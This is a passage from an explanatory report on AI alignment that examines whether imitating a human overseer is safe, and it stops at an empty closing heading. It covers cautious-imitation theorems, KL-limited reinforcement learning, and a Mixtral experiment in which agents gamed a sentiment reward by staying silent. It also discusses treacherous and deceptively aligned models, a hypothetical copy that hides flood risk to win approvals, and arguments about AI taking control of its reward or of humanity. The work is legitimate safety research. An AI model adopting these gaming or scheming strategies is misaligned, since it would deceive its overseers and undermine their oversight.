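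The assurance has to cover the copy's whole working life. Most theory of imitation, including the bounds for long sequences of steps, assumes that the learner practises on many separate runs and that a failure in one does no harm to the next. That is true of a self-driving car in a simulator, which starts again after every crash, but not of the engineers' copy, because they have only one railway. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a result for a copy that is never reset. The copy can start out knowing nothing about Bob, as long as it can ask him what to do.

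### A copy that asks when its models disagree

The copy holds a list of candidate models of Bob, each with a weight that represents how plausible it is. At every decision it goes through four steps:

1. It updates the weights using Bayes' rule, so that models which predicted Bob's past decisions well gain weight. Only decisions that Bob made himself count as evidence.
2. It goes down the list from the heaviest model and keeps each one whose weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The developers choose *α*, and a smaller value keeps more models.
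3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
4. It picks an action with those probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over the copy asks Bob to decide.

Suppose two models remain, and the copy has to approve a station plan or send it back.

| | Approve | Send back | Ask Bob |
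|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | |
| Model B | 90% | 10% | |
| The copy | 70% | 10% | 20% |

If model A is right, Bob approves 70 per cent of the plans that the copy refers to him, so together they approve 70% + 20% × 70%, or 84 per cent, of all plans. That is 1.2 times Bob's own rate, or 1 plus the probability of asking him. In general, while the true model is among those the copy keeps, no action is more than 1 + *q* times as likely as it would be with Bob, where *q* is the probability of asking him. An action that Bob would never take therefore still has a probability of zero.

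Each answer also changes the weights the copy gives the two models. Model A gave three times the probability that model B did to Bob sending the plan back, so if he does, equal weights become 3 to 1. With *α* at 1 per cent, five such decisions in a row remove model B, and the copy stops asking about plans of this kind.

One plausible model is enough to prevent a disaster, whereas a majority vote would need most of them. If a sensor fails, and model A assigns zero probability to Bob switching off the pumps while model B assigns 40 per cent, the copy will never switch them off on its own initiative.

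### Three theorems

Let *w* be the starting weight of the true model of Bob, *m* the number of possible actions, and *q*<sub>*t*</sub> the probability of asking Bob at step *t*.

*Questions become rare.* On average, over an unlimited number of steps,

Σ *q*<sub>*t*</sub>³ ≤ *s*, where *s* = (*m*/*α*³)(24/*w* + 12)

The copy may never stop asking Bob questions altogether. If *q*<sub>*t*</sub> fell as 1/√*t*, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but Bob would have answered about 2,000 questions after a million steps and would keep getting more.

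*The copy probably never discards the true model.* The chance that it keeps the true model at every step is at least 1 − *α*/*w*. If the true model's starting weight *w* is one in 1,000 and *α* is one in a million, that chance is at least 99.9 per cent.

*Unlikely events stay unlikely.* Let *p* be the probability that some bad event happens within *t* steps with Bob in charge. Let *P* be the probability that it happens with the copy in charge and the true model still on its list. Cohen and colleagues' final formula is complicated, but it comes from a simpler inequality in their proof:

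*P* × exp(−(*t*²*s*/*P*)<sup>1/3</sup>) ≤ *p*

As *p* approaches zero, *P* must too. The theorem assumes no limit on how bad the event can be, whereas earlier results assumed that each mistake does at most a fixed amount of harm.

*P* falls extremely slowly as *p* falls. In the two-model example, with *w* at one half and *α* at 1 per cent, *s* is 120 million. To guarantee that *P* is no more than 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, *p* would have to be below about 1 in 10<sup>99,000</sup>. The theorem is therefore useful for things that Bob would never do, but gives practically no protection against things he would do once in a billion years. There is also a 2 per cent chance (*α*/*w*), on top of *P*, that the copy discards the true model.

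The bound is loose because the first theorem limits only the average amount of asking. The proof therefore has to allow for a bad event that happens mainly in the unusual lives in which the copy asks far more often than average. Cohen and colleagues think better bounds may exist.

The third theorem also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whether Bob or the copy chose it. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Bob choosing an action and the copy choosing it are physically different events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. For example, a contractor might try tricks on software that he wouldn't try on Bob.

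### 487 questions to a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tried their method on a made-up travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and photogenic surroundings. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or 1. The copy begins with a model of her for every combination of these twelve probabilities, which makes 3<sup>12</sup> models, or about half a million.

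A client leaves for good once the record of recommendations is more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under their own. A client who always wants a Michelin-starred restaurant leaves after a single recommendation of one without a star.

Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the copy asked the demonstrator an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. That is about 4 per cent of the requests, because on most steps no client needed a restaurant. The copy stayed cautious even after it had learned a great deal. In one run, by step 1,000, it was almost certain of a model that gave a particular combination of features a 22 per cent chance for the second client. The copy still gave that combination only 11 per cent, the lowest figure from any model it had kept.

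The method did far better in this test than the theorems guarantee. With the test's settings, which included an *α* of 10<sup>−14</sup>, the bound *s* is about 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>, which would allow a question at every step for far longer than the age of the universe. But the test was easy, since the true demonstrator was on the list and her preferences never changed.

### The price of the guarantee

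Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no candidate model will exactly match a real person like Bob, though all their theorems require one that does. They think it plausible that if the closest candidate rarely causes a certain disaster, the copy will rarely cause it too, but they haven't proved this. If every candidate assigns some small probability to switching off the pumps, the lowest of those probabilities is no longer zero.

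The developers also have to choose *α* without knowing *w*, the weight of the true model, because they don't know which model is true. If they set *α* too high, the copy may discard the true model, and if they set it too low, the copy will keep asking Bob questions. The usual advice would be to keep *α* a fixed fraction of *w*. The bound on the number of questions then grows as 1/*w*⁴, so if the true model has a tenth of the weight, the bound is 10,000 times as large.

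Christiano considered how bad this could get in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Cohen's post presenting the work. Suppose there are *N* equally weighted models, only one of which is right, and *N* decisions to make. At all but one of the decisions, a single wrong model disagrees with all the others. At the remaining decision, every wrong model recommends the same catastrophe. The copy can't tell which kind of decision it faces, so it must ask Bob every time. The number of questions therefore grows at least as fast as 1/*w*, and Christiano thought *w* could easily be less than 1 in 2<sup>100,000,000,000,000</sup>.

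Cohen agreed about the growth, and said the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the hard case was unrealistic at the start of training, when most wrong models are wrong about nearly everything. If each answer from Bob eliminates half of the remaining wrong models, 20 answers raise the true model's weight from one in a million to about one half. He also suggested letting Bob make the first decisions himself, so the true model has a reasonable weight before the copy takes over.

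Some of the models that survive this might be treacherous, meaning that they predict Bob correctly until a well-chosen moment and then predict something harmful. The number of questions would then depend on how much weight such models have compared with the true one, and Cohen and Christiano disagreed about that. Christiano said that if the models were a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the true one took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one. Each extra bit halves a model's weight, so the treacherous model would have 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, times the weight of the true one. Cohen guessed that the true model would be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both what Bob would do and when to deviate from that. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one.

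Kosoy proposed a different rule for a copy choosing between two actions. The copy acts only if the models supporting one action outweigh those supporting the other by more than the total weight of all treacherous models, or if no model supports the other action. Otherwise it asks. Treacherous models then can't change its decision, and most early questions remove about half of the remaining weight. Christiano accepted that this settled how many questions the copy would need if Bob is perfectly consistent. But the number still depends on the ratio of treacherous weight to true weight, and he thought there was a significant probability that this ratio is 2<sup>100</sup> or more.

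The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the predictions of every plausible model at every decision, whereas Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run only one model most of the time. Hubinger thought that most of the danger comes from the ways real training departs from ideal Bayesian reasoning. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, agreed that the work mostly leaves aside what makes the problem hard in practice, but he considered it real progress on an idealised version.

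### A million copies at once

The theorems describe one copy with one history. To apply them to Bob's army, the engineers could treat all the copies' decisions as one sequence and have the copies share one list of models. Every copy would then learn from each answer Bob gives. The guarantee would compare the copies with an army of real Bobs, so it wouldn't cover the bus timetable that cuts off a hospital, which a team of faithful copies might also produce.

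The sequence would also be a million times longer, which multiplies the *t*² in the third theorem by a trillion. And the theorems assume that Bob answers each question before the next decision. If each of a million copies has a 1 per cent chance of asking a question at a given moment, Bob gets about 10,000 questions at once.

Separate lists have a different drawback. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of discarding the true model, about 1,000 copies in a million could discard it. With a shared list, that risk arises only once, but if the true model is discarded, every copy loses it.

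Small excesses also multiply over many decisions. If the copies have a 0.1 per cent chance of asking at each decision, then after 1,000 decisions a sequence of events can be up to 2.7 times more likely than with Bob, and after 10,000 up to about 22,000 times more likely. Christiano noted that a tree of *N* copies may therefore need to keep the excess per decision down to about 1/*N*, and he expected the number of questions to grow at least in proportion to *N*. Cohen doubted that a larger excess would be good enough. With a million copies, Bob might have to answer something like a million questions before the engineers could trust the whole tree.

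Asking Bob can also do harm. An unprecedented flood would be new to every copy, so they might all stop work in the middle of it and wait for him. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano listed this kind of simultaneous stoppage as an open problem. Kosoy's answer was to start with a single AI project that works out how to organise the world, instead of putting AI in charge of trillions of robots. Fewer systems could then stall at once, but this would also mean giving up most of the army of copies.

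### Training the copy to earn rewards

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation itself against several arguments that it could lead to human extinction. But developers seldom stop at imitation, because they want a system that does better than its demonstrator. They train the copy further by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward, and limit how far its behaviour may move from the original copy's, as measured by KL(agent‖copy). They hope that a system close to the copy will also be close to Bob.

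*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, which Cohen wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell, explains why this can fail. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are at most two miles apart. This rule is called the triangle inequality, and KL divergence doesn't obey it. Take again the copy that switches off the pumps once in 10,000 decisions, though Bob never does, and an agent that behaves exactly like it:

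* KL(agent‖copy) = 0
* KL(Bob‖copy) ≈ 0.0001
* KL(agent‖Bob) is infinite

Imitation training makes only the second of these small, and the developers' limit applies only to the first. Neither controls the third, which is the one that matters for safety.

Reinforcement learning can make the gap much worse. If the copy takes an action with probability one in 10,000, an agent that always takes that action has a KL divergence from the copy of ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). A limit of 10 nats therefore still allows the agent to make the copy's rare mistake every time.

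### Waiting for something new to happen

A careful imitator has to give some probability to many such slips, because it has never seen Bob in most situations and can't rule out strange behaviour there. Cohen and colleagues made this precise for an ideal copy that considers every possible program as a model of Bob and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length.

For any model of Bob and any simple event that has never happened, such as the network's first day with a million passengers, there is a second model that is identical until that event and afterwards does whatever earns the most reward. Its program is Δ bits longer, where Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and how much reward to aim for, plus a small constant. Its weight is therefore at least 1/2<sup>Δ</sup> of the original's.

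Bob's record can't lower that share, because both models have made exactly the same predictions so far. The same argument applies to every model on the list. So when the event happens, the copy must give a probability of at least 1/2<sup>Δ</sup> to Bob turning into a reward maximiser, however dutiful he has always been. An agent can then adopt that behaviour for the rest of its life, and

KL(agent‖copy) ≤ Δ bits

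The agent could imitate the copy perfectly until the event occurs and still have its whole allowance left. If Δ is 100 bits, the total is at most about 69 nats. The paper recommends limiting the total rather than the rate, because even a limit of 0.01 nats per word allows 100 nats over 10,000 words.

More recordings of Bob hardly help. They include more of the simplest events, so the events that haven't happened yet take longer to describe. But the length of the shortest description of any event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

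Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be even worse. Even with a perfect copy of Bob, an agent allowed a distance of 0.01 would move one percentage point of probability to whatever earns the most reward, even if Bob would never do it. With a perfect copy and a KL limit, anything Bob never does stays impossible.

The theorem concerns an idealized system that no computer can run. It shows that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward fits within the limit, but it doesn't show that training would find that policy. The danger also depends on the assumption that such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, because a capable agent could permanently secure the highest reward by taking control of the reward from its overseers.

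### A teacher who says nothing

The same paper tests part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. In each conversation, an agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, another program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent also started out as Mixtral, and the researchers limited its total divergence from the original model to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

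An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more replies and more reward. The agents learned to say nothing, and the student usually said nothing back. Agents with an allowance of 20 nats used much of it early on to establish the silence, then needed almost no more to maintain it. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. Agents with 10 nats stayed silent only part of the time.

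GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7 per cent of cases and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7 per cent. When conversations were twice as long but the total allowance was the same, the 20-nat agents left an even larger share of their turns empty.

Choosing an action that had a probability of about one in 22,000 adds 10 nats of divergence. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they were right, the agents were within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people Mixtral imitates. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody knows the true frequency.

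The experiment supports the claim that an agent can adopt simple behaviour that its base model hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test whether agents wait for unprecedented events, or whether high reward generally goes with simple behaviour. The resulting behaviour, a teacher being rude, was also far less serious than a catastrophe. The experiment was small, with seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward.

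### "Would never do" and "might never do"

The paper's remedy is to keep the agent close to the cautious copy from the 2022 work instead of an ordinary one. While the true model is on its list, the cautious copy never gives an action a higher probability than Bob would. Lower probabilities in the copy mean a higher divergence for the agent, so

KL(agent‖cautious copy) ≥ KL(agent‖Bob)

An agent that stays within 10 nats of the cautious copy therefore also stays within 10 nats of Bob, as the developers originally intended.

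Suppose a sensor fails in a way Bob has never seen. One model, with 99.9 per cent of the weight, puts the probability that he switches off the pumps at zero. Another, with 0.1 per cent, puts it at 20 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian copy averages the two and gets one in 5,000, so an agent with an allowance of 8.5 nats can switch off the pumps every time. The cautious copy takes the lower figure, zero, so no finite allowance lets the agent do this.

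Cohen and colleagues describe the ordinary rule as "don't do anything that you know I would never do", and theirs as "don't do anything I might never do". If the agent is unsure whether Bob would ever do something, only their rule forbids it.

Their rule gives full protection only against things that Bob would *never* do. If he makes a certain disastrous mistake once in 10,000 decisions, an agent held to within 1 nat of him could still make it nearly 16 per cent of the time. The agent will also sometimes find no permitted action and have to stop and ask for help, so Bob must stay available, though the 2022 theorem implies that the copy will need him less and less.

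Nobody knows how to build the cautious copy for a large language model. Several trained networks could stand in for the list of models, and the copy could ask for help when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite earlier experiments along these lines in which the imitator became more robust, but in all of them the environment could restart after a failure. The 2024 paper expresses reluctance to endorse the idea where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. If the networks all wrongly predict that Bob will switch off the pumps, they won't disagree, so the copy won't ask for help.

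### Caution about rewards instead of behaviour

Readers of the paper on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic difficulty, which is that the plan seems to work only until developers want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. One reader replied that if past rewards are a guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The response was that rewards can be a guide where behaviour isn't, because someone might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps they would never take themselves. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the point, since they expect their method to allow "decently-superhuman" performance but not the best possible. Another commenter suggested checking that an agent's work looks normal both word by word and in summary, because a conversation full of silences would look odd in summary even if each silence was only a small departure from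 normal.

Developers can instead make the agent cautious about its reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusts the model that scores a language model's answers so that it gives low scores when uncertain. Training without a KL limit produced poor answers when the ordinary scoring model was used. When the pessimistic one was used, the language model did better without the limit than with it, even though it ended up far from where it started. This suggests a large divergence isn't bad in itself. But the researchers measured how often one model's answers beat another's, and that rate would hardly change if a model caused a disaster once in a million answers.

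Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, combine caution about reward with a trusted human mentor. Real rewards run from 0 to 1, but the agent considers it possible that some action could bring a huge loss. Once it expects high rewards, it has a lot to lose, so it avoids untried schemes that might plausibly lead to that loss. It hands control to the mentor whenever its predicted reward drops below a set level.

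Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent needs its mentors less and less often, and that its average shortfall relative to the best mentor shrinks towards zero. They also prove that the agent never brings about a simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. That rules out waiting for something new and then seizing control, at least if seizing control is simple to describe and no mentor ever does it. Like the guarantee for the cautious copy, this one depends on the people in charge behaving well, because once a mentor has caused a certain kind of event, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it too.

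## Whether an imperfect copy is only less able or also unsafe

Suppose two copies of Bob each submit a plan that puts the ticket hall below the flood level. One copy misread the survey. It made an error of *ability*, because it wanted what Bob would want but failed to achieve it. The other copy has come to want approvals instead, and has noticed that reviewers approve more plans when the flood risk is hard to find. It made an error of *aim*, and may have pursued approvals very competently.

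The two plans could be identical, in which case every measure of fidelity in this report would score them the same. But if Bob points out the flood level, the first copy moves the hall, while the second looks for a better way to hide the problem. Greater skill would prevent the first copy's mistake but make the second copy more dangerous. Errors caused by a lack of skill appear wherever the work is hard, while errors caused by a wrong aim will tend to appear where the checks are weakest.

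Christiano holds that imperfect copying need only cause errors of ability. Those errors could still do harm, since a copy that switches off the pumps by accident drowns the crew. But the developers would face an engineering problem rather than a copy working against them.

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

His replies to the 2018 critique, together with an essay from the year before, amount to four claims:

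1. A system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong thing, not because it is inaccurate.
2. Developers can train inaccurate imitators that do no such optimising.
3. Inaccuracy in those imitators therefore costs ability and leaves their aims alone.
4. If the copies are also corrigible, they help their overseers find and repair the faults that remain.

Christiano expected such imitators to "mess up all over the place". He thought they might not even be competent, and amplification would then have to make up the difference. He wanted an arrangement in which a copy could be a lot dumber than Bob and still be aligned.

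The first claim is plausible for random errors. If a copy decides as Bob would, except that it picks at random once in 1,000 decisions, its bad decisions are unrelated to each other. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Christiano made conditional on solving two problems that he considered hard and that nobody had solved.

One is *informed oversight*. A smarter agent examines what the copy does and how it decided to do it, perhaps by sharing some of the copy's weights, so that the agent can tell when an action serves a hidden purpose. The other is *worst-case reliability*. Developers need to find situations in which a copy is especially likely to do something terrible, prove that there are none, or understand the copy's workings well enough to see why it won't. Christiano saw no reason to be very pessimistic about either.

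Both require an overseer smarter than the copy. Christiano hoped to get one from amplification, with a team of trustworthy copies from one generation overseeing the training of the next. But a single generation with hidden aims could then corrupt all the later ones, because it would be checking them.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky calls this difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer wants an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily test the program by running it and counting its moves, and can easily train the AI to score well on that test. But a program would also pass if it solved the cube while switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile-phone signals. The developer wanted a program that does X and only X, but the test checks only for X, and no one can list every hidden extra behavior in advance.

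This gives careless developers an advantage, since they can train on the test for X and stop there. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that such difficulties would together add two years to a careful project.

Bob wouldn't hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver, so an exact copy of him wouldn't either. This was why Yudkowsky found Christiano's work exciting.

Christiano, however, didn't rely on exact copies. He argued that training for X may produce an agent that is itself pursuing Y, so its actions serve both. The agent would then have a reason for the phone signals, and an informed overseer might find that reason in the agent's thinking even if the program looked harmless.

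The example is about errors of aim. A random slip might make the program crash or run slowly, but it would hardly ever produce a working transmitter, because a transmitter has to be designed. If Christiano's second claim holds, Bob's copies should make few mistakes like the phone signal. But hidden extras can also arise without scheming. For example, developers who keep the most convincing plans will favour those that understate the flood risk.

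### A copy with reasons of its own

Hubinger, whose 2021 essay started the exchange about Bob, was more worried than Christiano about what ordinary imitation training produces. He thought a model trained until it seems to behave like Bob, with no other guarantee about it, would be clearly unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train. Such a model would probably, in his view, have an objective of its own that happens to lead to behaviour much like Bob's. The copy that works for approvals would fit this description, since it imitates Bob well for as long as good planning is the best way to win approval.

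Developers might try to expose such a model by comparing its predictions with what real people do. In 2018, Yudkowsky worked through a version of this test, imagining a million powerful predictors, some honest and some not, and an organisation of people who exchange a quadrillion messages. A dishonest predictor needs to tamper with only a billion of those messages, so it shifts one millionth of its probability away from the truth. Each comparison with a real person multiplies its odds relative to an honest predictor by 0.999999. After a million comparisons its odds have fallen by a factor of about 2.7, and after seven million by a factor of about 1,000.

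Even that isn't enough, because among a million predictors that each gamble differently, about a thousand could gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage by luck. Yudkowsky therefore put the requirement at 14 million comparisons, which would take one person more than 38,000 years at a day each. Christiano's best guess was that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons per dishonest predictor. But he had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors at all, and put more hope in looking inside the models.

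Hubinger's answer was to decide first what kind of imitator would be safe. He thought that amplifying Bob, with no imitation, would very likely be both safe and superhuman. A model that was really trying to imitate the amplified Bob might then be safe too, except that most agents with this goal would do dangerous things to achieve it. For instance, they might seize computers to simulate him more accurately.

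To rule this out, Hubinger would give the imitator a goal about its own outputs and not about the state of the world. Its only goal would be for its current answer to match the one the amplified Bob would give. He cited a proof by Alex Turner that the usual incentive to gather resources disappears when a goal concerns only an agent's own actions and observations. The model would also need a concept of its output that no new fact about the world could change. Hubinger called this a robust Cartesian boundary and expected any powerful model to understand the world well enough to have one.

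Two complications remained. First, agents that reason alike can cooperate without communicating, since each knows that the others will choose as it does, and a large group of copies seems well placed to do this. Hubinger proposed a decision theory that ignores such reasoning. Second, an agent might shape other agents to serve its goal, so he would draw the boundary to exclude them.

Yudkowsky asked whether Hubinger had in mind an old-fashioned chess program with a known objective instead of a modern trained network. Hubinger said no, and explained that he was so far addressing only which model to aim for, a separate question from how to train it. He argued that safe imitators of this kind are simple enough for training to find, but accepted that developers would still have a lot to do to make sure of getting one. He gave no training method in the exchange that would produce one.

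### Copies that help with their own repair

Christiano's fourth claim comes from his essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He uses "corrigible" broadly to describe an AI that helps people work out whether they built it correctly, keeps them informed, and leaves them in control. Earlier writers had mostly discussed narrow cases, such as an AI that lets people switch it off.

He argues that a copy can be corrigible even if it is only roughly right about what Bob wants. Even with a rough model of Bob, it can predict that he wants it to stop when he presses the off button, or that he doesn't want it to lie to him. A smarter copy should get these right more often. By contrast, if an AI accepts correction only because it shares Bob's long-term goals, a slight difference between its goals and his could make it his adversary.

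A corrigible copy also wants its successors to be closer to Bob than it is, because it knows that its picture of his wishes is imperfect and that he would like the picture to improve. Christiano concludes that there is a "basin of attraction", a wide range of starting points from which successive AIs move towards acceptable behaviour. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a walker who strays drifts back to the middle, rather than along a balance beam, where one bad step causes a fall.

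In the recursion for successive generations, suppose each generation adds 2 points of drift away from what Bob wants. As long as the total stays below 10 points, the copies remain corrigible and help Bob remove half of the drift they inherit, so the drift settles at 4 points. If one bad training run then adds 9 points instead of 2, the drift reaches 11, the copies stop helping, and the drift rises by 2 points every generation after that. The basin protects against the many small errors, and Christiano is betting that large ones are rare enough to treat as separate emergencies.

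He admits that learned corrigibility does not protect a model against reliability failures. A copy may be corrigible on every ordinary input but not on some unusual one. He also calls his account simplified and not at all formal.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an essay in reply, compares the developers to shipbuilders who can test their cargo ship only on a lake. They will find and fix the leaks, but the customer needs the ship to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Fixing every problem that appears on the lake won't achieve that unless the builders understand how the ocean differs. An AI faces its equivalent of the storm once it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

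One of the essay's examples, drawn from human psychology, is that someone might defer to an imagined supervisor only on matters where the supervisor knows more. If one of Bob's copies had that habit, it would look perfectly corrigible in every early test, then stop deferring as it came to know more than Bob. It couldn't warn him, because it too would be guessing how it would behave later. If the developers caught a lapse and trained against it, they couldn't tell whether they had removed the cause or only taught the copy to pass the test.

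According to the essay, better testing improves the odds somewhat, but failure is close to certain with present methods. The essay bases that estimate on a list of ways an imagined AI could go wrong undetected, and acknowledges that a creative person might list too many. Still, it identifies a real gap in the basin argument, which explains why copies would want to repair faults that they or Bob can see but is much less informative about faults that neither can see.

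A forum commenter who had argued with Christiano about this described a thought experiment they had worked on together, in which humans try their hardest to be competent and corrigible assistants to some aliens and to avoid any catastrophe. As the commenter remembered it, Christiano thought the aliens could train the humans well enough to help with something as large as a pivotal act. The commenter was doubtful at first, because the humans might need to know a great many details of alien life to avoid a disaster.

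The commenter later became more optimistic. There don't seem to be many ways to wipe out the aliens, and well-meaning humans could probably recognise those ways in advance about as well as the aliens could. The humans would still make mistakes, and might unintentionally manipulate the aliens on a large scale. But a big team of aliens attempting the same task might run similar risks.

This thought experiment supports the idea that helpers can misunderstand a great deal about those they serve without doing them lasting harm. It doesn't show whether training produces such helpers, because it assumes that the humans are trying their hardest.

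### An imitation that nobody could mistake for a person

Cohen and Hutter argued in *AI Magazine* in November 2025 that the danger from imitators is small. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had it would accept human extinction, so an imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be very easy to tell from a person. Because training is aimed entirely at making the imitator hard to tell from a person, Cohen and Hutter want anyone who predicts this outcome to justify every step.

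Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite view. Yudkowsky has argued that anything able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. They accept that this may be true, but point out that a plan computed to predict a person is only a set of values in a computer's memory. Something else would have to carry it out, and predicting the person gives no reason for that to happen. Another argument is that "do X in the best possible way" may be a simpler rule than "do X as a person would", so the imitator might learn the first rule. They reply that a system clever enough to take over the world could surely notice that people don't plan that way.

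Cohen and Hutter's reply to Hubinger concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which a part of the model that has its own goal imitates Bob during training to avoid being changed, then acts on that goal later. The original 2019 argument was only that this could happen, and its examples came from reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to imitators and find two faults in it.

First, the scheming part would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that it will one day act in the world. Nothing it has experienced supports those beliefs. Training keeps a part of the model only if it helps predict Bob, and it can do that with a much simpler picture of the world, in which nothing exists beyond the current calculation.

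Second, training would gradually remove the scheming part of the model. Part of the model must work out what Bob would do, and throughout training the schemer's only useful act is to let that answer through. Cohen and Hutter point out that this takes no intelligence. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions, so training should gradually repurpose the schemer's parameters for prediction. The schemer can't prevent this, because letting the answer through is its only safe move and gives it no way to steer the adjustments.

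They expect the same result even if the schemer shares its parameters with the part that predicts Bob. They compare this case to a network that learned both to identify the subjects of pictures and to name the artists of recordings. If its trainers stop using recordings, it will slowly get worse at naming artists. Still, they don't claim this argument is conclusive, and they trust it less than the replies that hold for any network design. It also applies only while training continues, so if the developers stop before the schemer has worn away, it will remain.

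A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that imitation is probably safe but thought the central argument was weak. Perhaps nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody could, in which case history doesn't show what people would do if they were able. Another reader replied that most people lose interest in more wealth and power well before that point, and that people usually gain power gradually. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and said they would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people took ten trillion dollars without others' consent, given the chance. The engineers would try to choose a Bob who wouldn't take the money, but they have never seen him with that much power.

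### From one imitator to a million

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about one imitator of one person, and it weakens in several ways for an army.

A single step towards a takeover might look like something Bob would do, even though a finished takeover clearly would not. A difference that even an ideal judge could hardly detect in one decision can be likely to show up over a million decisions, as with the copy that rarely switches off the pumps. So excellent imitation in each decision doesn't guarantee good imitation across all of them.

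It is also unclear what an organisation of Bobs should resemble. No person has ever worked as a million copies, so the fact that no person has taken over the world is weaker evidence about the organisation than about a single Bob. The organisation could do harm even if every member were faithful and well-meaning. After the first generation of Christiano's scheme, the models imitate a team rather than a person. Cohen and Hutter's premise about human behaviour then applies to the team's members, and extending it to the team would require a further argument.

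Developers may also need more than imitation. One participant in a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper pointed out that people who work on a project for months keep learning, and that an AI doing the same would need some way to keep updating its weights. He expected this to be something other than imitation. Cohen and Hutter regard reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead as a serious extinction risk and want governments to regulate them separately. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that keeping such an agent close to an imitator doesn't reliably make it safe.

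There is still a decent argument that a single imitator trained only on human behaviour is unlikely to turn against everyone, but it gives much less assurance about what a million such imitators would do together.

### Wrong labels that cancel out

Some evidence suggests that learning systems tolerate errors in their training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on correctly labelled examples mixed with large numbers of randomly labelled ones.

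| Images | Randomly labelled examples per correct one | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | over 90% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet, a much harder collection | 5 | over 70% (right answer among five guesses) |

In the first row, only about 11 labels in every 101 were right, barely more than guessing would give. But each of the nine wrong digits appeared only about 10 times, so the right digit was still the most common label. The effects of the random labels on the network largely cancel out, which leaves a small push towards the correct answer. The network needs more correct examples as the noise increases. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, it needed 2,000 correct examples with 10 random labels per correct one, and 10,000 with 50.

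Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong digits more common than others, and performance held up until the most common wrong answer was nearly as common as the right one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a matching result for evenly spread noise. With enough data, certain networks become as accurate as possible if the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of categories, or 90 per cent for ten digits.

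A participant in another forum discussion asked why people shouldn't be reassured about advanced AI, given that networks can learn from mostly wrong labels. The participant reasoned that biased human ratings should make an AI slightly worse at its job, not lethal. One reply was that 90 per cent accuracy is far too low for a powerful system that people will use a vast number of times. Another reader thought that an AI able to reflect wouldn't make independent errors, because it would notice that a decision to kill everyone was unlike its other decisions and look for the mistake. On that view, what matters is how much error the AI can tolerate while its goals are forming.

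Rolnick and colleagues assumed that no adversary had chosen the wrong labels. Their labelling errors could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. Bob's copies are likely to make mistakes that do depend on the case, such as missing the flood risk in a certain kind of survey. The wrong answer would then be the most common one for those cases, and a network trained on the copies' work would learn it. Recognising digits also involves no aims that training could damage, so these experiments measure only ability.

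### Bad advice that spreads

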